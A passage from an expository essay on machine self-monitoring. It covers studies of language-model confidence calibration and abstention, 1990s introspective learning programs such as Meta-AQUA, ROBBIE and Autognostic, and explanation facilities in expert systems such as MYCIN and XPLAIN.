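One program built on the same ideas did make a well-grounded self-report. ALFRED, which took typed commands about trains, could reply that it did not know the word "Metro" and ask for its meaning. Once the user explained that "Metro" meant the Metroliner, ALFRED carried out the command. ALFRED based its report on a search of its stored knowledge that failed to find the word, so adding the word would have changed the report. Language models have no such store to search, so they must get any sense of what they know some other way.

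### How well language models state their confidence

Research on this question goes back at least to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022). According to the 2026 survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, that paper measured confidence partly by the probability a model gave to words such as "True" when checking an answer. Later studies that asked models to state their confidence as a number were less encouraging. The survey describes results in which models seemed to imitate how people in the training text talk about certainty, and others in which models such as GPT-4 were overconfident however the researchers phrased the request.

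*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) describes overconfidence as a well-established finding. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that every main model it tested overstated its confidence on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option questions on which these models got only 16 to 29% right. All of them were still overconfident when asked for a percentage instead. The size of the error depended on the task, partly because of base rates. A model that always says 80% will be overconfident on a hard test and underconfident on an easy one.

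Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, measured both properties in nine models on 100 difficult problems in text, code and images. Each model gave a score from 0 to 1 before solving a problem, with instructions not to calculate anything, and another after answering. They call the first score a feeling of knowing, a term from psychology. They also fitted a small statistical model to each language model's two scores. This statistical model works like the correction table for program B. The table gives results for six of the nine language models. Its AUROC and first error figure use the score given after answering.

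| Model | AUROC | Calibration error | Calibration error after fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.745 | 0.112 | 0.087 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.762 | 0.171 | 0.193 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.756 | 0.298 | 0.121 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.873 | 0.408 | 0.056 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.737 | 0.528 | 0.149 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.655 | 0.518 | 0.044 |

GPT-OSS resembles program B. It had the best discrimination in the table, and its poor calibration was easy to correct. Gemma 4 is closer to program A. After fitting, it had the lowest calibration error of the six models, but its reports still separated right answers from wrong ones only weakly. Its feeling of knowing was barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.534. Only Sonnet 4.6 met the researchers' standards on every measure without correction. Each model was tested on 100 problems, so small differences in the table mean little.

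A correction to a model's confidence reports can also become outdated when the model learns new facts. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained seven models on new facts and compared the models' answers with their judgements about whether they could answer. Accuracy rose in all seven, but the AUROC of the judgements fell in six. The worst case was Qwen2.5-3B, whose AUROC fell from 0.739 to 0.519 while its accuracy rose by 12 percentage points. After the training, some models judged that they could not answer questions they would have got right, while larger ones tended to judge that they could answer questions they would have got wrong. Retraining the judgements after the models had learned the new facts repaired the damage and kept most of the gain in accuracy.

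The models' judgement therefore behaved more like an outdated performance profile than a direct readout of what they currently knew. Fu and colleagues also found that the signal behind the judgement was strongest about two-thirds of the way through the layers, whereas earlier work had located factual associations about one-third of the way through. This fits the idea that the judgement is a separate computation which draws on the facts but can stop matching them.

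### Testing confidence without asking for it

A model's stated confidence may be mere imitation, so it is weak evidence of self-monitoring. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) borrows a method from research on animals, which can't state their confidence but can decline a test they expect to fail.

In the Delegate Game, a model either answers a question itself or passes it to a teammate, and the aim is to maximise the number of questions the team gets right. The model first sees 50 earlier questions, marked to show which ones the teammate got right. A good player should pass the teammate the questions it would probably get wrong itself. Ackerman identified those questions by first testing each model on the same set without the game. The study covered 17 models that six companies released between early 2024 and August 2025. It used two sets of questions, one on science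 and one on obscure facts, each in multiple-choice and short-answer form.

A model could play well just by spotting questions that look hard for anyone. Ackerman therefore controlled for features such as topic, length and human ratings of difficulty, and where possible for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. After these controls, many models still tended to keep the questions they had answered correctly before, but the effect was small and few models showed it on all four sets. The highest correlation for any model on any set was about 0.3, which accounts for roughly 9% of the remaining variation in the decisions.

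Past correctness is a crude measure of confidence, because a model can be confidently wrong. For models whose token probabilities were available, Ackerman also measured how evenly the model had spread its probability over the options in the earlier test. This measure of uncertainty predicted delegation better than past correctness did, with correlations of up to nearly 0.5. Newer models generally did better on both measures. The effect was smaller but mostly remained in a stricter version of the experiment, where the model had to choose between answering and delegating before it produced any answer.

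Models also used poor clues to decide when to delegate. Almost 30% of the question features that predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. For example, several models delegated questions with numerical answers more often, even though they were better than average at these. OpenAI's models tended not to delegate, in some cases even to a teammate with a perfect record. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet ever made the team more accurate than its better member, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the question sets.

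Ackerman also asked models how confident they were. Their stated confidence usually followed the surface features of the question more closely than their game decisions did, and it followed their earlier uncertainty less closely than those decisions did. The decisions were therefore better evidence of a model's internal uncertainty.

The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate what it would answer. The model sees a question from the earlier test without its previous answer, is told that answer was wrong, and must choose a different one. It therefore has to work out what it would have said and avoid that. Some answers change whenever the prompt changes, so Ackerman compared the result with a neutral version in which the earlier response had been "lost in transmission".

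Many models changed their answers more often than in the neutral version, but even the best reached only about half the possible increase. Ackerman checked whether guessing, picking implausible options or answering more erratically could account for some of this. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini showed an increase on both multiple-choice sets that none of these could explain. They weren't the models that did best in the Delegate Game, so judging whether one knows an answer and anticipating what the answer will be may be separate abilities.

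### Declining to answer and thinking for longer

Ackerman's results are correlations, but Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal state in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They recorded the confidence of four models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions again with an option to abstain. Confidence predicted abstention far better than the difficulty of the question or the other explanations they tried. They then calculated the difference between Gemma 3 27B's activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions. Adding this difference to the model's activations made it abstain less often, and subtracting it made it abstain more often.

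This is good evidence that an internal signal controls the decision, but it is less clear that the signal represents only confidence. The researchers defined a high-confidence question partly by how little probability the model gave to abstaining, so the added pattern may have included some direct preference for answering.

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question and rate their confidence, and only later decide whether to show the answer to a user or say "I don't know." In four models that answered without a chain of thought, the rating predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with a typical difference in AUROC of 0.13. The same difference was only about 0.02 for the probability the model had given to its chosen option. This probability also separated right answers from wrong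 ones better than the rating did.

A rating that measures only the chance of being right would also predict abstention well if the model abstains whenever the rating falls below some threshold. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the rating that it shared with the token probabilities. The remainder still predicted abstention but was close to chance at predicting correctness. The same pattern appeared in four reasoning models. "I am 90% sure" seems to mean something like "I would stand by this", which makes it partly a disposition report, although it sounds like a statement about the answer.

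The link between confidence and behaviour is weaker when the decision is how much to think. Cao and colleagues sorted each model's problems by stated confidence and compared the length of its reasoning on the most confident 30% and the least confident 30%. Accuracy generally rose with confidence, so the monitoring worked to some extent, but length showed no common pattern across models. Anthropic's models often wrote less when confident, as one might hope, while several open-weight models wrote more.

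The open-weight models' behaviour may be reasonable. The value of computation is low for both hopeless and easy questions, so low confidence can be a good reason to stop. Oh and Gobet describe a similar pattern in human memory, where people who fail to recall something search longer before giving up if their feeling of knowing is strong. Reasoning length alone therefore can't show that a model isn't using its confidence. A better test is whether acting on the reports would improve the model's performance.

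### Acting on the reports from outside

Cao and colleagues ran such a test by building a controller around Claude Sonnet 4.6. The controller used the model's two confidence scores to decide whether to accept an answer or try again, up to a maximum of four attempts. For each new attempt, the model received its earlier answers and its stated doubts about them, but not its earlier reasoning. If there were several attempts, a separate call to the model, which did not include the scores, chose between them. On 1,859 questions, accuracy rose from 48.3% to 56.9%, and the average cost per question rose from $0.29 to $0.78. Making four attempts at every question and having a model produce a final answer from them reached only 53.7% and cost $1.42 per question.

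The gain came from questions on which the model had reported low or medium confidence. Accuracy rose from 16% to 42% on low-confidence questions and from 36% to 55% on medium-confidence ones, but fell slightly, from 67% to 64%, on high-confidence ones. So the model could have solved many of the questions it was unsure about, and its confidence reports helped to identify them.

It is less certain how much of the improvement depended on the reports. In a smaller test on 100 questions, the full system scored 47.0%, while a version that made the same number of extra attempts on randomly chosen questions scored 45.7%. With so few questions, that difference could easily be chance. The reports were also little use for choosing between attempts at the same question, because the confidence scores barely changed between attempts.

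A confidence report can therefore be useful to a person even if the system that produced it doesn't use it. Neither calibration nor discrimination depends on what the system does next. In the metacognitive loop, the programmers connected monitoring to control. With a language model, a user or another program can make that connection. Liu and colleagues give the example of a clinical system that outputs "I don't know", so that the case goes to a doctor.

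A confidence report may even tell a person more when the system has not acted on it. If program B had withheld the four answers it rated at 90%, the user would have received only the six it rated at 95%, all of them correct. This would have served the user better, but the ratings would no longer have distinguished between the answers. This is an inference from the example, not a finding of these studies, but it suggests that a careful system's confidence reports could look uninformative because the system has already used the information in them.

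A person who relies on a model's stated confidence needs a record of how often the model was right at each confidence level, and Fu and colleagues' results suggest checking that record again whenever a developer updates the model. If an agent working alone reports low confidence in one step of a task and then carries on to the next, the report can't prevent a mistake unless a person or a controller sees it in time.

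## Programs that explained their own failures

A low-confidence report indicates that an answer may be wrong, but not why. In the 1990s, several researchers built programs that searched for the causes of their own mistakes and then changed how they reasoned. Researchers call this search blame assignment. Cox (1996), in *Introspective Multistrategy Learning*, compares it to repairing a lawn mower. The owner can see that a loose wheel is making the mower veer off course, but has to work back from a strange noise and badly cut grass to their cause. The fault may even lie with the person pushing the mower. The order of repairs also matters, since refueling a leaking tank before welding it may set the mower on fire.

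A program's mistakes are hard to diagnose because usually only its conclusions are visible. Cox's program, Meta-AQUA, therefore kept a trace of its reasoning.

### Meta-AQUA and the barking dog

*Introspective multistrategy learning* (Cox and Ram, 1999) describes Meta-AQUA, a program that read simple stories and tried to explain the events in them. Another program, Tale-Spin, generated the stories. They take place in a house where the lodger, a musician called Elvis, keeps marijuana and the police sometimes visit.

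In one story given to Meta-AQUA, a police dog sniffs a vase and barks at it. Meta-AQUA's definition of barking allows only living things as targets, so the program generates the question of why the dog barked at the vase. It retrieves from memory the explanation that dogs bark when threatened, and hypothesizes that the vase threatened the dog. Nothing confirms this, so it sets the question aside. An officer then takes marijuana out of the vase and makes an arrest. The story ends with the statement that the dog barks if it detects the marijuana. This contradicts the hypothesis, so Meta-AQUA stops processing the story to look for the cause of its error.

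By now the trace contains the question, the explanation the program retrieved, its reasons for choosing it, and the result. Meta-AQUA classifies the failure and uses the classification to look up a stored failure pattern, a general causal account of how reasoning can go wrong. The pattern it finds here describes a common problem for learners, who may lack the right explanation in an unfamiliar situation and apply an old one that doesn't fit. The program matches each part of the pattern to a part of the trace and checks that the facts the pattern requires are present. If they aren't, it tries another pattern.

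The resulting diagnosis has three parts. The definition of barking was too narrow, the program had no explanation involving the detection of drugs, and its memory supplied the threat explanation in a situation where it didn't apply. The failure pattern also comes with learning goals, which specify how the program's knowledge should change. Here the goals are to reconcile the definition of barking with what the dog did, and to keep the two explanations apart in future. A planner, of the type that other programs used for stacking blocks, then arranges Meta-AQUA's learning methods into a repair plan:

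1. Broaden the definition of barking to include objects as targets.
2. Generalise the new explanation from this dog and this vase to dogs and containers.
3. Store the general explanation in memory.
4. Adjust the retrieval conditions, so that barking at a living thing brings up the threat explanation and barking at a container brings up the detection explanation.

The definition has to change first because the later steps use it. After these repairs, when a dog in another story barks at a refrigerator, Meta-AQUA predicts contraband before the story mentions any.

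The contradiction in the vase story is one of five failure types that Meta-AQUA could recognise by comparing what it had expected with what happened.

| Failure type | What happens |
|---|---|
| Contradiction | The program expects one outcome and gets another |
| Unexpected success | The program expects to fail but succeeds |
| Impasse | The program tries to find an answer but can't, and then receives it |
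| Surprise | An event shows that the program should have made a prediction, but it made none |
| False expectation | The program expects an event that never happens |

These types are symptoms, like the mower's strange noise. Cox and Ram listed the causes separately, as 16 faults. A fault could involve the program's knowledge, goals, reasoning methods or input. In each case, either the item itself or the program's selection of it could be missing or wrong. The working version of Meta-AQUA considered only the four faults that involve knowledge.

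### A diagnosis that changed

In a later story, the dog barks at a rug that hides marijuana. A rug is neither a living thing nor a container, so Meta-AQUA retrieves neither of its explanations and reaches an impasse. The story then supplies the answer. The trace looks the same whether the program never had a suitable explanation or had one and failed to retrieve it.

Meta-AQUA first wrongly diagnoses a missing explanation and sets out to learn it. When storing the supposedly new explanation, the program compares it with similar items in memory and finds the one from the vase story. It then changes its diagnosis to a retrieval failure and merges the two explanations into one about dogs barking at hiding places.

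The corrected diagnosis is well grounded because it depends on what the program's memory contains. If the vase story had never occurred, the same procedure would have confirmed the original diagnosis. However, the trace alone wasn't enough, and the program needed an extra check. Cox and Ram acknowledge that their method always finds the old explanation but requires an unacceptable amount of searching.

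Forgetting also required a special notation, because a trace lists events and forgetting is the absence of an event. Cox and Ram let a failure pattern mark an item as present in the program's long-term memory but absent from its working memory.

### What the Meta-AQUA experiment tested

Cox and Ram compared three versions of Meta-AQUA on the same stories. The full version diagnosed each failure, set learning goals and planned its repairs. The second applied its learning methods in random order, without learning goals. The third did not learn. A version earned one point for asking a question about an odd or interesting event, one for giving any answer, and one more if the researcher judged the answer correct.

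The largest number of conflicts between learning methods occurred in the fourth of six runs, which had 24 stories.

| Run four | With learning goals | Random order | No learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 38 | 38 | 32 |
| Questions answered | 28 | 15 | 13 |
| Correct answers | 25 | 7 | 1 |
| Total points | 91 | 60 | 46 |
| Attempts to learn | 8 | 26 | 0 |

The point totals understate the difference in understanding. The version that did not learn got only one answer right but earned half as many points as the full version, because most of its points were for asking questions. The random version tried to learn more than three times as often as the full version but gained much less from it. On one story, about a bored mother who wants to play ball, the random version scored 6 points and the version that did not learn scored 7. Learning methods can undo each other's changes, so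 applying them in the wrong order can be worse than not learning.

Across all six runs, totaling 166 stories, the full version scored on average 102.7% more points than the version without learning, and the random version scored 65.7% more. The advantage of learning goals varied widely. The full version beat the random one 103 to 66 in one run, but only 85 to 81 in another.

These results don't show whether Meta-AQUA's explanations of its failures were correct. The random version diagnosed its failures, assigning blame by the same method as the full version, then called a learning method for each fault directly, in shuffled order. Comparing the two learning versions therefore tests how the program used its explanations. The comparison with the version that didn't learn doesn't isolate the explanations either, because that version lacked both diagnosis and repair. Cox and Ram called the random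 version "semi-introspective" and left a test without blame assignment for future research.

The experiment did not score Meta-AQUA's diagnoses directly. The 25 correct answers make it unlikely that most of the diagnoses were wrong, since repairs based on bad diagnoses would seldom have helped. The experiment could have tested the diagnoses by planting known faults in the program's knowledge and counting how many it found, or by replacing its diagnoses with random ones and measuring how much its performance dropped. Meta-AQUA also could not check its own repairs, because the final step of its algorithm, evaluating what it had learned, was never implemented.

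Cox and Ram also did not settle when a diagnosis is worth the computation, since keeping a trace, assigning blame and planning repairs all take a lot of it. They suggested using the full procedure only when the available learning methods could interfere with each other, and perhaps skipping it when a failure has too many symptoms to sort out.

### ROBBIE and the description of ideal reasoning

Meta-AQUA looked for known patterns of bad reasoning. ROBBIE, which planned routes for a simulated robot on a street map, instead compared its reasoning with a description of good reasoning. To plan a new route, it retrieved a stored route for a similar trip and adapted it. A good plan therefore depended on judging similarity by the right features, but at first ROBBIE used only the start and end locations.

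Fox (1995), in *Introspective Learning for Case-Based Planning*, points out an apparent paradox in this approach. A complete description of ideal reasoning would amount to a program that reasons ideally, which would have no failures to explain. Fox therefore started from a list of possible failures and wrote the assertions needed to detect them. Two of these assertions were that the planner would retrieve exactly one stored route, and that no other route in memory would be more similar to the current problem than the retrieved one.

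Some assertions were general, such as "the retriever will find a case", while others referred to particular data structures in the planner. ROBBIE needed the specific ones to detect a failure, since a program can't check whether it has finished adapting a route without a definition of a finished route. The general assertions helped it search for the cause because they connected one stage of planning to the next without covering every detail.

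ROBBIE could also find mistakes in plans that had worked. When the robot reached its destination, the program reconstructed the route the robot had taken and searched its memory for the most similar one. Ideally, this would be the route it had retrieved at the start. If a different route was more similar, ROBBIE had made a poor choice, and it then followed links between assertions back through the earlier stages of planning.

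If the search led to the assertion that the planner had considered all the relevant features, ROBBIE looked for a feature it had ignored but the final route shared with the better match. For example, both routes might start and end on the same side of the same street. ROBBIE then added this feature to the ones it used for retrieval. It could detect and explain other kinds of failure, but could repair only this kind.

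Fox tested ROBBIE on 26 sequences of the same 40 locations. ROBBIE started each run with three stored routes. Some sequences began near those routes and gradually moved further away, while others were random. ROBBIE went through each sequence 20 times with introspection and 20 times without, storing new routes in both conditions. Fox measured success by the number of routes in memory at the end, since ROBBIE stored a new route only after reaching the goal.

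Introspection raised the average number of stored routes in 25 of the 26 sequences. The average gain across all sequences was about three routes, and the largest was just over ten. For each sequence, Fox pooled the results from both conditions and drew 50,000 pairs of random samples from the pool to see how often chance alone would produce such a difference. By this test, the gain was statistically significant in 21 sequences.

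Introspection also made retrieval more selective. In a typical sequence, ROBBIE treated an average of 30 to 45% of stored routes as good matches by the end of a run, compared with 60 to 70% without introspection. *Using Introspective Reasoning to Refine Indexing* (Fox and Leake, 1995) describes the aim as considering fewer candidates while making it more likely that ROBBIE could adapt those it retrieved.

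In the other five sequences, introspection made no significant difference. The clearest case was a random sequence in which ROBBIE reached only about 10 of the 40 goals and did slightly worse on average with introspection. According to Fox, a program that rarely succeeds stores few routes, so the closest match in its memory may share only unimportant features with the final route. Adding those features can hide useful routes in later searches and cause more failures. ROBBIE also had less evidence about its mistakes when it failed often, because if the robot never reached its goal, there was no final route to compare with its memory and ROBBIE might be unable to trace the failure to a missing feature.

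Unlike the Meta-AQUA experiment, Fox's comparison removed introspection entirely, so its results are evidence for the whole process of detecting, explaining and repairing failures. The results don't show how many of ROBBIE's explanations were right. A third version that added a randomly chosen feature after each failure would have shown how much the choice of feature mattered.

### Autognostic and the purpose of each step

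Stroulia and Goel, in *Learning Problem-Solving Concepts by Reflecting on Problem Solving*, treat a program as a device whose parts each have a function. Their system, Autognostic, used a self-model that divided a program's task into smaller tasks. For each task, the model listed the inputs, the outputs, and a relation that should hold between them, along with the methods for carrying out the task and the kinds of knowledge those methods used.

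Stroulia and Goel first applied Autognostic to Router, an existing route planner. Router could work out a route from a map divided into neighbourhoods or adapt a route from memory. One of its steps might look up the neighbourhood of the starting point. The relation for this step would be that the neighbourhood contains the starting point, so if the step returned a neighbourhood on the other side of town, Autognostic could detect the error before Router finished planning.

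A check can fail because the program reasoned badly or because its self-model is wrong. Autognostic used the final answer to decide which had happened. If a step broke its stated relation but Router still produced an acceptable route, Autognostic could revise its description of the step. This method was fallible, since a faulty step can lead to a good answer by luck, but Meta-AQUA and ROBBIE had no comparable way to correct their self-models.

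Sometimes every step passed its check but the user wanted a different route. The user then supplied that route, and Autognostic searched for a reason why Router had not found it. Router might have chosen the wrong method, for example, or ignored a relevant property of the map. In the second case, Autognostic could add a step that took the property into account.

According to Stroulia and Goel's *Evaluating a PSM specification language in Adaptive Design*, Autognostic began its search for a cause at the first step that had broken its relation. If none had, it began with the overall task and narrowed from there. It could attribute the failure to a step, the way the steps fitted together, or Router's knowledge of its world. After a repair, it ran the failed problem again, and if the repair hadn't worked, it looked for a cause again. This made its explanations easier to test than Meta-AQUA's,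 although a repair can succeed without addressing the true cause.

To measure longer-term effects, Stroulia and Goel gave the original Router 150 random problems. They then trained Autognostic on three different sets of 40, supplying the shortest route whenever Router missed it. In a separate experiment, they instead supplied the route that took the least searching to find. After training, they gave Router the 150 problems again and found statistically significant improvements in route quality and reasoning speed. But they had drawn the training problems from the same 150, so part of the improvement may have come from problems whose answers Router had already received. Stroulia and Goel also connected Autognostic to a design program, a simulated robot and a physical robot, which is better evidence that the modelling language was general than that Autognostic's diagnoses were accurate.

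### A complete and truthful trace

Meta-AQUA, ROBBIE and Autognostic all relied on three assumptions: that the program had a complete and truthful record of its reasoning, that a designer had supplied a self-model, and that the cause of any failure would be on a list drawn up in advance. Their builders were not writing about language models, so any claim about whether those models meet the assumptions is an inference.

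The old traces were truthful because the programs' builders wrote both the code that made each decision and the code that recorded it. They were complete only in that they usually contained enough information to tell the listed faults apart, though the rug story showed that they might not.

Nothing in a language model's design guarantees that its chain of thought records how it reached its answer, although people often treat it as a trace. A developer can get a fuller record by saving every activation while the model runs. That record is accurate and, unlike Meta-AQUA's, complete. But activations have no labels, so somebody would have to interpret them before Meta-AQUA's failure patterns could match anything.

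An agent that uses a language model as one of its parts can have a more useful trace, because its software can log each file it opens, each search it runs and each call to the model. If the agent quotes the wrong price, the log may show that it opened last year's price list. If it opened the right list and still gave the wrong price, the log shows that the fault is in the language model, but not what went wrong inside it.

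### A self-model supplied by a designer

The designers of the older programs described how the programs worked, so the programs did not have to discover it. Fox wrote ROBBIE's assertions, and found that connecting the planner to them took less than two weeks once the model of its reasoning existed. No designer could write a comparable description of a language model, because its detailed computation comes from training rather than a step-by-step plan. What a language model learns about itself in training, such as the chatbot's statement that it is a transformer, is no substitute, because it need not depend on the computation behind the model's answers.

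Stroulia and Goel explicitly assumed that if Autognostic's self-model described a step by means of a relation, the program used its knowledge of that relation to carry out the step. This was reasonable for Router because its builders could read the code. It may be false for a language model, as Lindsey's example of misdescribed calculations suggests. If a model adds two numbers correctly by an unusual method but describes the one taught in schools, the sum still has the right relation to the inputs, so a check like Autognostic's would not detect the false description.

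Autognostic's method for revising its self-model wouldn't help either, because the method started from a mismatch between the description and the output, and there is no such mismatch here.

### A closed list of faults

A list of possible faults makes diagnosis manageable but misses any fault that isn't on it. Meta-AQUA could only trace failures to faults in its own knowledge. If the real problem was a poor goal or a bad reasoning method, the best result was no diagnosis, and a worse one was a wrong diagnosis from a stored pattern that happened to fit.

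The list did make Meta-AQUA's reports more honest in one respect, because the algorithm returned an impasse instead of an explanation when none of the patterns fitted. ROBBIE could likewise suspend its search for a cause if it lacked the necessary information, and resume when the information arrived. Anyone who inspected either program could see when it had failed to explain something.

Nobody has a complete list of the faults that can occur inside a language model, but the model can still explain a mistake by naming any cause that people commonly give, such as misreading the question or forgetting a condition. It has no obvious equivalent of Meta-AQUA's impasse unless training has taught it to check for evidence or to admit when it has none. A fluent explanation from a language model is therefore weaker evidence that it has found a cause than a completed diagnosis from Meta-AQUA was.

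Training a language model assigns blame for an error by calculating how a small change to each parameter would affect it, then adjusts the parameters to reduce it. This can correct a mistake without anyone identifying its cause, and it leaves the model no account of the correction to report later. The older programs, by contrast, had to describe a fault before they could repair it.

### Recent descendants

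Cox continued this line of work with Oates and Perlis, and their 2011 proposal for an integrated architecture led to a system called MIDCA. One of its reasoning cycles deals with the world, and the other examines a trace of the first and can change its goals or methods. MIDCA combines Meta-AQUA's explanation of failures with the metacognitive loop. Its designers still defined the trace, so it relies on the same assumption that the important steps appear there.

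*A Metacognitive Architecture for Correcting LLM Errors in AI Agents* (Kim, Islam and Goel, 2026) tests more directly whether the old methods can help language models. Goel had worked on Autognostic, and the new system uses the same type of self-model. The system is part of SAMI, an agent that introduces students to each other in an online computer science course at Georgia Tech. Over ten semesters, SAMI served more than 11,000 users. It uses the language model gpt-4o-mini to extract details such as hobbies and locations from students' posts, stores them in a database, and searches the database for matches.

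Suppose a student mentions Seoul and SAMI wrongly records it as the student's current home. When the student complains, SAMI compares the complaint with the task descriptions in its self-model and picks the closest, in this case extracting details from posts. If nothing is close enough, it reports that it found no relevant task. Otherwise, the language model compares the complaint with the original post and the stored data, and classifies the error. SAMI then looks up the matching repair, changes the student's location to Atlanta, and sends a step-by-step explanation.

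Kim and colleagues took their list of errors from 32 problems reported while SAMI was in use. Four types remained unsolved: details that weren't in the post, details SAMI missed, details it misunderstood, and changes in a student's circumstances. They tested five cases of each, using real student data and short complaints they wrote themselves. They planted the errors, except in the cases where the student's circumstances had changed. The researchers knew the right diagnosis in advance, so this was the kind of test that the Meta-AQUA experiment lacked.

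SAMI correctly identified both the task and the type of error in 15 of the 20 cases, and made the intended change in 18. Most of the wrong diagnoses came from complaints that were too brief, such as "It's ML for Trading". In a preliminary analysis with more detailed complaints, SAMI succeeded in all 20 cases. The test gives little evidence of SAMI's ability to choose between tasks, though, because extracting details was the right choice every time.

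Kim and colleagues judged the explanation correct and complete in all 20 cases, including the five with a wrong diagnosis. This was possible because they graded the explanation of the revision, not of the original error. SAMI can describe the revision reliably because ordinary software carries it out and the self-model represents its steps. A student can therefore reasonably believe the statement that SAMI changed the location from Seoul to Atlanta, but should be more careful with the statement about why it was wrong.

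The self-model also treats all of gpt-4o-mini's work on a post as a single step. "Misinterpretation" labels the error, much as "contradiction" did in Meta-AQUA, but doesn't identify what in the language model caused it. The repair corrects one student's record and leaves the language model unchanged, so SAMI could make the same mistake with the next student who mentions Seoul. Meta-AQUA had far less general ability, but it changed the knowledge that had misled it and did not repeat its mistake about the refrigerator.

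## Explanations built separately from the reasoning

Unlike SAMI, where ordinary software carries out only the repairs, a rule-based expert system uses ordinary software for all its reasoning, so it is easy to explain how the program reached its answer. The builders of these systems found that users often wanted something else, and some builders eventually wrote programs that ignored the record of the reasoning and worked out a more convincing explanation afterwards. Language models are now often criticised for doing much the same thing, though nobody planned it.

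### How MYCIN answered "why"

MYCIN, the Stanford program that recommended antibiotics, worked backwards from a goal such as identifying an organism. It looked for rules that could settle the goal, then treated the conditions of those rules as further goals, and asked the doctor for facts along the way. According to Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, it recorded this process in a history tree, including each goal, the rules it tried and why any rule failed.

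In one consultation, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. MYCIN replies that it is trying to determine the category of the organism. It lists three facts already established about the organism, then displays the rule it is trying to apply. Under this rule, an infection caught outside hospital is strong evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's scale) that the organism belongs to a particular family of bacteria. A second WHY moves one level up the tree, and MYCIN replies that the category will help identify the organism. HOW moves down the tree. When the doctor asks how MYCIN established the result of a laboratory stain, it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question the doctor answered.

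These explanations were unusually well grounded. MYCIN's rules combined about 60 basic functions, each with its own English template, so editing a rule also changed its explanation. But MYCIN could not read the code of its rule interpreter, the component that decided which rules to try, so the programmers had written their own knowledge of the interpreter into the explanation routines. If someone had changed the interpreter without updating these routines, MYCIN would presumably have kept describing the old one.

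### What the rules left out

In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls that soon after joining the MYCIN project in 1975, he was puzzled by its rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to young children. He understood every word of the rule but not why it was correct.

Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, gives the steps missing from MYCIN's rule about prescribing tetracycline to children. The drug accumulates in developing bones and can permanently blacken a child's teeth. MYCIN did not represent this effect on bones and teeth, so it could only repeat the rule. Doctors often couldn't explain the rules they followed either, or did so slowly and tentatively. The steps behind a rule are usually the same for every patient, so an expert can skip them without making worse decisions.

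Clancey noticed these omissions while trying to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. The wording of some rules also hid their purpose. One rule required a patient to be over 17 and an alcoholic. The age condition was there to stop MYCIN from asking whether a child was an alcoholic, although it looks like a medical claim. MYCIN also tried the rules for each goal in the order people had entered them. The true answer to "Why did you ask about alcoholism before steroids?" could therefore be that somebody had typed in the alcoholism rule first, which fully explains the program's behaviour but teaches a student no medicine.

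Clancey wrote a program to supply reasons for MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules about bacterial meningitis. It related each rule to the usual course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. One rule linked alcoholism to a bacterium that normally lives in the mouth and throat. The program explained that alcoholics are more susceptible to infection and may inhale secretions that carry organisms into the lungs.

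MYCIN did not reason through the steps of an infection to make a diagnosis, and Clancey doubted that it should. Most of those steps can't be directly confirmed, and doctors often identify an organism before they work out how it entered the body. A program that reasoned through every step would be slow and would need evidence that doctors rarely have. The explanation that helps a student understand a diagnosis may therefore differ from the reasoning that reaches it efficiently.

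### Recording the programmer's reasons

Swartout tried to supply the missing reasons by recording them while the program was being written. He tested this approach on a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a drug that strengthens the heartbeat but is poisonous in slightly larger amounts. The program recommended a lower dose if the patient's blood had too much calcium or too little potassium.

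When a doctor asked the original version why it wanted the calcium level, it answered that it was beginning therapy, that this involved checking sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. This was true, but it didn't explain why calcium mattered. Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, compares the program to a cook who follows a cake recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. The programmer knew the reason, but the program could work without it. Its explanations also included internal bookkeeping, such as adding a condition to a list, which was more likely to confuse a doctor than help.

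Swartout's system, XPLAIN, therefore wrote the advice program itself and kept a record of how it had done so. It had a store of medical facts and a separate store of general principles about treatment. One principle was to give less of a drug if the patient has a condition that causes the same danger as an overdose. XPLAIN applied it as follows:

1. It took the goal of anticipating digitalis poisoning.
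2. It searched the medical facts for conditions that could cause the same danger as too much digitalis, and found high calcium and low potassium. All three can make other parts of the heart take over the setting of its rhythm, which may lead to a dangerous irregular heartbeat.
3. For each condition, it wrote code to check for the condition and reduce the dose.
4. It stored the goal, the principle and the facts alongside the code.

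When a doctor asked why the new program needed the potassium level, the program could explain the shared danger and the resulting change in dose. It could also leave out bookkeeping steps, because XPLAIN had marked which steps were medically important.

It would have been easier to write the explanations in advance and attach them to parts of the program. Swartout rejected this partly because a programmer could change the code without changing the text. A language model's learned statements about itself have a similar weakness.

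XPLAIN's explanations were faithful to how the program was designed. Like the original, the finished program didn't reason about heart rhythms while it ran. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) describes the record of the design as the reasoning behind the expert system's methods. A trained language model comes with no such record.

### Explanations reconstructed on purpose

Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, argued that a trace of a program's detailed steps suits the engineers who maintain the program much better than its users. A good explanation for users often has to reorganise the reasoning and add knowledge that the program didn't use. They therefore treated explanation as a separate problem from the reasoning, to be solved by its own process.

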